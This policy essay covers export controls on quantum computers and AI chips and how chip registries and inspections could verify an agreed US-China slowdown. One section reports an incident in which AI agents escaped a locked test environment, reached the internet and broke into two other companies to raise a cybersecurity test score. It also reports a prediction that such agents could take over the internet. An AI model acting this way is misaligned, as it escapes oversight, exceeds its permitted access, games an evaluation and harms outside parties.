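A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. A large enough one could break much of the encryption now in use and simulate materials that ordinary computers cannot. In 2024 Britain, France, Canada and several other countries adopted nearly identical controls on quantum computers, and the United States followed that September. Each acted under its own law, because the Wassenaar Arrangement can add controls only with the consent of all its members, including Russia.

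Their limits combine the number of working qubits with the error rate of a basic operation on two qubits:

| Working qubits | A licence is needed if the error rate is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The error rate matters because errors accumulate. A calculation of 1,000 operations has a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error if the rate is 0.1 percent per operation (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a 90 percent chance if it is 0.01 percent.

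Stepped thresholds in a control table give designers an incentive to stop just short of them, the same incentive that the AI chip limits gave Nvidia. Quantinuum's Helios quantum computer, announced in November 2025, had 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 percent. Two more qubits would have brought it under export controls, though the narrow gap may be a coincidence.

Unlike a supercomputer, a large quantum computer cannot yet be replaced by several smaller ones. Two 50-qubit machines cannot do the work of one with 100 qubits, because the calculation has to involve all 100 together, and engineers cannot link machines well enough to do this on a large scale. A limit on each machine therefore works for now, although better links would change that.

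The controls also cover some components, including powerful refrigerators that cool chips to within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero. Quantum computers built on superconducting circuits need these refrigerators, but those that hold single atoms in place with lasers or electric fields do not, so the refrigerators are a choke point for only part of the industry.

Agreement among suppliers is fairly good. The American rule lets companies export without individual licences to countries that have adopted equivalent controls, which rewards governments for joining. China is outside the group and builds its own machines. Zuchongzhi 3.0, which Chinese researchers described in March 2025, had 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.4 percent. That error rate was too high to meet the limit, so at that time the controls could still deny China machines better than its own.

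It is hard to identify the size at which a quantum computer becomes dangerous. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a common form of encryption would take a little under a million qubits of the kind then available. Export limits that start at 34 qubits therefore restrict research machines that are far too small to break codes. An early control can prevent dependence on exports that a government would later want to stop, but it also hinders research that might show which machines are dangerous. When New Scientist asked about the limits in 2024, governments declined to publish the analysis behind them.

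### Accidents and misuse at home

Because export controls leave the developer at home free to continue, they do nothing about accidents or misuse there.

OpenAI had such an accident in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident made the company pause its own model training. Even the strictest chip controls on China would have made no difference, because OpenAI needed no export licence to run its own agents on its own computers.

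Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cited this incident as a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

A lead over China could still help indirectly. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a larger American lead provides more time and negotiating leverage. But the time helps only if developers use it for safety, and competition at home may prevent that. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival but only three weeks ahead of an American one. If it stops for two months to fix a problem, it stays ahead of the Chinese company but falls behind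 the American one. Widening the gap with China would not ease this domestic competition. The United States would need domestic rules or an agreement among its companies to do that.

### Could control of chips support an agreed slowdown?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to build better ones. The signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

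Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. He outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely
- pacing of the frontier.

One idea was to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause and wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

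Monitoring chips is a natural way to check compliance with such an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers cannot train frontier models without large numbers of chips, and that governments can control where chips go or change how they work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners record every chip and its location, and update the entry at each sale. Countries in the agreement could also share one list of destinations to which chip exports need a licence from an international authority.

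*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. With its smaller supply of computing power, a follower that starts six months behind and cheats would need 12 months to catch up, but with as much as the leader has, it would need only 4.4 months. Deterring cheating in the second case takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 ÷ 4.4). This is a good argument for keeping the chip controls during an agreement, because they give inspectors more time.

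The existing controls would provide much less of the monitoring itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls assume somebody can check how chips are used after a sale, detect diversion, and stop buyers from renting or combining equivalent computing power, but do not supply the means to do so. Location verification would fill part of the gap. Avellar and her co-author Erich Grunewald think that checks on a chip's location, user and use could also help monitor international agreements. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls the science of verification "nascent".

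Chips that have already escaped control are a problem for any registry. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If 5 percent of them went to one hidden site, the site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. The site would draw about 46 megawatts, so satellites might spot its cooling equipment, but inspectors would have to know where to look.

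An agreement would also have to cover chips that export controls deliberately exclude. ChinaTalk estimated that China had about a seventh of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors would do most of their work outside China, much of it in American companies' data centres. Beijing would want the same evidence about those data centres that Washington wanted about Chinese ones. A registry built from US export licences would omit chips sold within the United States.

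### Chips as a threat and as a reward

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and chip rentals abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

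The objection has force whatever Beijing's motives are. A pause keeps each side in its current position, so the side that is behind has less reason to accept one. If it also believes the leader will use the pause to tighten the chip controls, it has more reason to cheat. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept permanent second place and conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

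A threat to restrict exports could work if it came with an offer, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar bargain for chips, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which members would restrict large exports of advanced chips to countries that had not satisfied an international inspectorate.

Chips are an awkward reward, however. Sending China enough of them to make the bargain attractive would move it from the 12-month case towards the 4.4-month one, and inspectors would need to do more just as the United States lost leverage. The United States cannot take back chips it has delivered. It could instead offer China rented computing power in audited data centres outside the country, and cut off access after a breach. China may not value that offer much, since it kept out most of the H200s the United States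 was willing to sell, and renting would make it depend on access the United States could withdraw.

Leicht and Singer think China's refusal to slow down reflects current rivalry and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Verification methods take years to develop, so waiting until then to start would waste time. The Institute for Progress, which wants strict chip controls, also recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. Engineers from both countries could test ways of counting chips and auditing training runs before either government agrees to any limits.
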